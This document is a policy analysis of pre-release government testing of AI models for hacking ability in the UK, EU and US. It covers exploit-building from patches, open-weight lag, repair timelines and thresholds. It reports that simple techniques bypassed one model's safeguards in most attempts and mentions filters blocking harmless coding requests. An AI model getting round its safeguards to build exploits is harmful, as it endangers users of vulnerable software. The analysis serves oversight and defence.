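| | United Kingdom | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead body | UK AISI, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre | AI Office; ENISA tests models for defence | NSA for classified hacking tests, CAISI for unclassified tests |
| Legal basis | None; developers volunteer | AI Act, enforceable since August 2, 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and voluntary agreements |
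| Access before release | Usual for three developers, but interrupted in September 2026 | Developers must test; officials have no routine test | Up to 30 days before release to partners, if the developer agrees |
| Publication | Many results, without dangerous details | Public rules, but Article 92 does not require published results | Since June 2026, only CAISI reports on Chinese models |
| Power to delay release | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model, but does not approve releases | None in the order; officials have used export controls and requests |

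## Does vulnerability discovery justify testing models before release?

The British, European and American arrangements differ in who can demand a model, but the argument for testing one before release is the same everywhere. It has four premises:

1. A new model may make attacks on computer systems much cheaper.
2. Once a developer has released the model, nobody can easily undo the release.
3. A government test can detect the danger in time.
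4. A warning from the test lets defenders act before attackers do.

### Do models make attacks much cheaper?

Some of the best recent evidence comes from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. Browser makers often publish the code that fixes a flaw days before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study such fixes for Firefox and work out what they repaired. For all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, the model built a web page that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited it. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours and cost about $1,000 in computing.

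That price excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, partly to build a realistic offline test environment, and about the same amount on Chrome, where the attacks failed. A criminal group would also have to pay some of these costs, but only once.

Cheaper exploits may not lead to much more harm. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's argument that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos Preview with little visible effect. He had concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally let everyone download Mythos in April. By October 30, after a month of serious flaws in PHP, GitLab and other popular software, he largely stood by this but was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. A criminal using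 the Firefox exploit, for example, would still have to set up the page and get people to visit it.

The evidence supports the premise well for the cost of building exploits and less well for the resulting damage. But two months without a disaster offers little reassurance, because attackers often exploit flaws months or years after they are published.

### Can a developer take a model back?

The developer of an open-weight model can't, and UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

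A developer can withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June when it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Doing so could stop further misuse, though it could not have recalled a stolen copy or any exploits that users had already built. The premise that a release cannot be undone therefore holds best for open-weight models, which the American scheme reportedly leaves out.

### Can testers find the danger in time?

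Thirty days is long enough for a basic measurement. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) 22 days after its release and published preliminary results for Kimi K3 within a week.

A month is often too short to show that a model is safe, because its score depends so much on how testers use it. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks. With a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human expert about 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, that rose to 10.5 hours, so a tester who stopped at the smaller budget would have missed most of the model's ability.

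Test results also depend on the testers' technique. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the company's success in finding flaws to better models and to its engineers' much improved methods of steering the models and filtering out false reports. Government testers may not have time to develop such methods, so a test in which a model finds few flaws is weaker evidence of its abilities than one in which it finds many.

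### Thirty days, six months and the time it takes to patch

Firefox also provides the best evidence that defenders can use a head start. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after it got access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," Mozilla wrote in *The zero-days are numbered*. But Mozilla got its early access from Anthropic, not through a government test. It also has a security team and a browser that now updates every week, and few hospitals or water utilities can move that fast.

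A head start ends when attackers get a comparable model. If they can't steal one or get round its safeguards, they have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated this lag in October using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind the estimate. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). It was also close to Mythos Preview, which scored 165.

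The estimate is a little optimistic for defenders because it seems to count back from October. Attackers had been able to download GLM-5.3 since about the end of August, five to six months after GPT-5.4 came out. Other estimates are similar:

- UK AISI compared release dates and found a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.
- Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months.
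- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated only 93 days in December, but for general ability, not hacking.

The true lag may be longer than these figures suggest. According to the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks underestimate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

These lags can be compared with the time a repair takes. Confirming and reporting a flaw might take two weeks, though that is only a guess. Anthropic estimates that a serious flaw then takes two weeks to patch on average. Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If a typical user needs that long to install the update, the whole repair takes 118 days. If the maintainer also needs the full 90 days that Anthropic has so far allowed, rather than two weeks, it takes 194 days.

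The table assumes that government testers start reporting flaws on the first day of their 30-day access. The attackers' lag in the table starts on the day the trusted partners receive the model.

| When attackers get a comparable model | Days available for repairs | Ordinary flaw (118 days) | Slow flaw (194 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day as the partners, through theft | 30 | Too late | Too late |
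| 93 days later | 123 | In time, by 5 days | Too late |
| Five months later | 180 | In time, by 62 days | Too late, by 14 days |
| Six months later | 210 | In time, by 92 days | In time, by 16 days |
| Seven months later | 240 | In time, by 122 days | In time, by 46 days |

The government's 30 days of early access change the result in only two cases, the ordinary flaw with a 93-day lag and the slow flaw with a six-month lag. In general, early access matters only when *G* < *T* ≤ *G* + *h*, where *T* is the number of days a repair takes, *G* is the number of days attackers lag, and *h* is the number of days early access adds. Most of the protection in the table comes from the lag itself, during which partners can use the model.

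Users don't all update on the same day, so a month's head start usually helps. Suppose that half of the vulnerable machines get the patch within 90 days, half of the rest within another 90, and so on. If an open-weight model catches up after five months, 39% of machines are still exposed to an ordinary flaw without the extra 30 days, compared with 31% with them. This reduction of about a fifth is useful but far from a solution.

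Even this benefit depends on testers looking for flaws in real software and reporting them immediately, which Executive Order 14409 does not direct them to do. If testers only measure the model's ability on a benchmark, repairs don't start until the partners receive the model.

Publishing a patch also shows attackers where to look, so they don't need a model as good as the one that found the flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 patches for the core of Windows, without the source code, and it produced eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build exploits from Firefox's fixes. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect users who are slow to update, but the corrected code was still visible. Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep the code private too until the update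 is ready to ship.

Early access to a model makes the most difference for software whose makers can patch and update it within weeks. A hospital that updates its scanners twice a year gains little from an extra month. The testing also has to find flaws that attackers could not have found with the models they already had.

### What does a government test add?

Developers already test their own models. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical" under its framework for grading model risks, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). The model reproduced 1,724 known flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that gave a user extra privileges. OpenAI also reported 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws to Mozilla, with suggested fixes. Another benchmark score would probably have added little to these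 findings.

A government test can add a second opinion from people with no product to sell. A developer racing competitors has reason to test lightly or interpret an unclear result generously, and outsiders see only what it chooses to publish. The NSA can also draw on its knowledge of real attacks. These are good reasons to check developers' results, but they don't require officials to repeat every test.

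Some developers want an outside body to test their models. Clark's *Import AI 465* summarises a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, for a standards body under federal oversight. Companies would voluntarily give it their models up to 30 days before release, and the arrangement could become formal once the tests were shown to work.

Critics fear that second step. In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, written for the James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) points to China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for public AI services in 2023. Regulators then began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. The American export controls in June make his worry about government pressure more than hypothetical. But Loesel supports voluntary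 testing by CAISI before release, and objects only to giving officials control over the release, which a test doesn't require.

### Where to set the threshold

The NSA's threshold is secret, but the choice of test will affect which models exceed it. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds known vulnerabilities, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It trailed both on ExploitBench, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A threshold set between the scores of GLM-5.3 and Fable 5 could therefore cover only GLM-5.3 if the test were CyberGym, and only Fable 5 if it were ExploitBench.

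A threshold for testing based on finding flaws would cover tools that software companies use to check their own code, and one based on building exploits would still cover some of them, because they use exploits to confirm flaws. Either threshold might miss a model that finds no new flaws but is good at turning published patches into attacks, which is a serious danger for anyone who updates slowly. Any threshold based on hacking alone would also leave biological dangers to CAISI's separate tests.

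A fixed threshold would go out of date as well. In October the best closed models scored 171 on Epoch AI's index. A new closed model that scored 158 would add little to what attackers can do, because they could already download GLM-5.3, which scored 160. A sensible threshold would be somewhat above the score of the best open-weight model and would rise as those models improve. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores come from only a few tests, so officials should run more tests on a model near the threshold before they decide.

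How many false alarms officials can accept depends on what the label leads to. A low threshold does little harm if the government only examines the model for a month while the developer finishes its own checks. But if the label tends to delay release, a low threshold could keep useful security tools from thousands of companies.

### Models outside the scheme

Developers can decline to take part in the voluntary reviews. Meta had not joined by June 24, when Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was urging it to do so. Congress could make testing mandatory. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment.

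Such a law would be hard to enforce on foreign developers, and a Chinese company can publish an open-weight model without US government approval. Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that governments could no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. The release of GLM-5.3 soon supported his argument. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues, who do not work for Anthropic, ran all their Firefox attacks without triggering a refusal.

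The White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its testing framework to companies, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

Testing closed models is still useful because it helps to forecast what open-weight models will soon be able to do. If testers find in January that a closed model can take over a typical hospital network, hospitals should expect criminals to have a similar tool, with no effective safeguards, by about the summer. UK AISI therefore describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, though it cautions that open-weight models may not repeat every jump by the closed ones. Forecasting this way requires only that enough of the leading developers take part to show where the frontier is.

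Foreign developers may also take their own precautions. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it worked on safety controls, and let selected security partners use the model first in controlled environments. The delay was short compared with any of the repair times above, and the safeguards turned out to be weak, but the company had accepted the principle of a staged release.

### Four responses to a test result

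A worrying result could justify warning defenders, giving them early access, strengthening safeguards or delaying the release. Each response costs more than the one before it, so officials should require better evidence for it. A response is worthwhile when the chance that the danger is real is greater than *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of the response and *b* is the cost of the harm it would prevent if the danger is real. The table uses invented dollar figures to show how the required chance can rise.

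| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Chance needed | What officials should be able to show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $2 million | $100 million | 2% | The model makes an attack newly possible or much cheaper |
| Early access | $6 million | $120 million | 5% | Partners can also use the model to fix flaws before attackers get a similar one |
| Stronger safeguards | $30 million | $150 million | 20% | Users can also get round the safeguards and gain more than free models offer |
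| Delayed release | $120 million | $200 million | 60% | Milder steps would also fail, and defenders will finish specific work in the extra time |

A warning needs the least evidence because it takes little effort to issue and defenders can ignore it. In June, leaders of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would dramatically accelerate cyber threats within months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations. Test results could make such warnings more specific, and a hospital is more likely to act on a warning about its own brand of firewall than on a general one. But officials shouldn't warn about every new model, or people will stop reading the warnings.

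A partner with early access might leak or misuse the model, so officials need evidence that partners can keep it secure and fix flaws quickly. Mozilla's record in April is good evidence of this for one company.

A capability test alone can't justify demanding stronger safeguards, because it is usually run with the safeguards off. Testers also have to try to bypass the safeguards, then compare what they gain with what GLM-5.3 or another free model already offers. Otherwise officials may try to stop something criminals can already do with a free model by demanding filters that block harmless coding requests, as Anthropic's did in June.

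The case for delaying release is the weakest because defenders want the same ability as attackers. The small company that sells software to dental clinics might have used the new model to find its missing check, and the flaw stays in place during the delay. A delay also keeps the new model from attackers, but they can find some flaws with the models they already have. As open-weight models improve, attackers will be able to find more flaws this way, and keeping a better model from defenders becomes harder to justify.

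Suppose NSA testers find that Tamarack's model can break into a common hospital firewall within an hour. The manufacturer expects to ship a patch in 12 days, and hospitals can install it within another week. If the model's safeguards can't reliably block the attack and no freely available model can carry it out, a delay of about three weeks would be reasonable. A general finding that the model is very good at hacking would justify a warning, and perhaps early access, but not an open-ended delay, because nobody could tell when it should end.

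### Testing after release

Further training can make a model more dangerous after its release without changing its size or design. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. The company trained it further by having it practise cyber tasks. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI safety institute found its ability to develop exploits was more than double that of GLM-5.2, which had come out only two months earlier. Anyone with enough computing power and skill can try the same with an open-weight model, so a test of the original version is a poor guide to its later variants.

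Better tools and larger budgets can have a similar effect, as they did for GPT-5.3 Codex and Mozilla. Falling prices make larger budgets affordable. On tasks that both models solved every time, UK AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6. At advertised prices, it would have paid $6.12 with GLM-5.2, which was released four months later.

Officials can't repeat every test every week, but they could retest when something relevant changes, such as further training by the developer, a new tool that lets the model work for longer, a large price cut, or a jailbreak that works on many kinds of request. Testers would still need the developer's help with a closed model, but they could test an open-weight one for as long as they like and publish the results without revealing an unreleased product.

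Retesting could also show that a model no longer needs special treatment. If a free model can do everything a covered frontier model can, defenders no longer learn much from the label, and officials could use their limited staff to test newer models.
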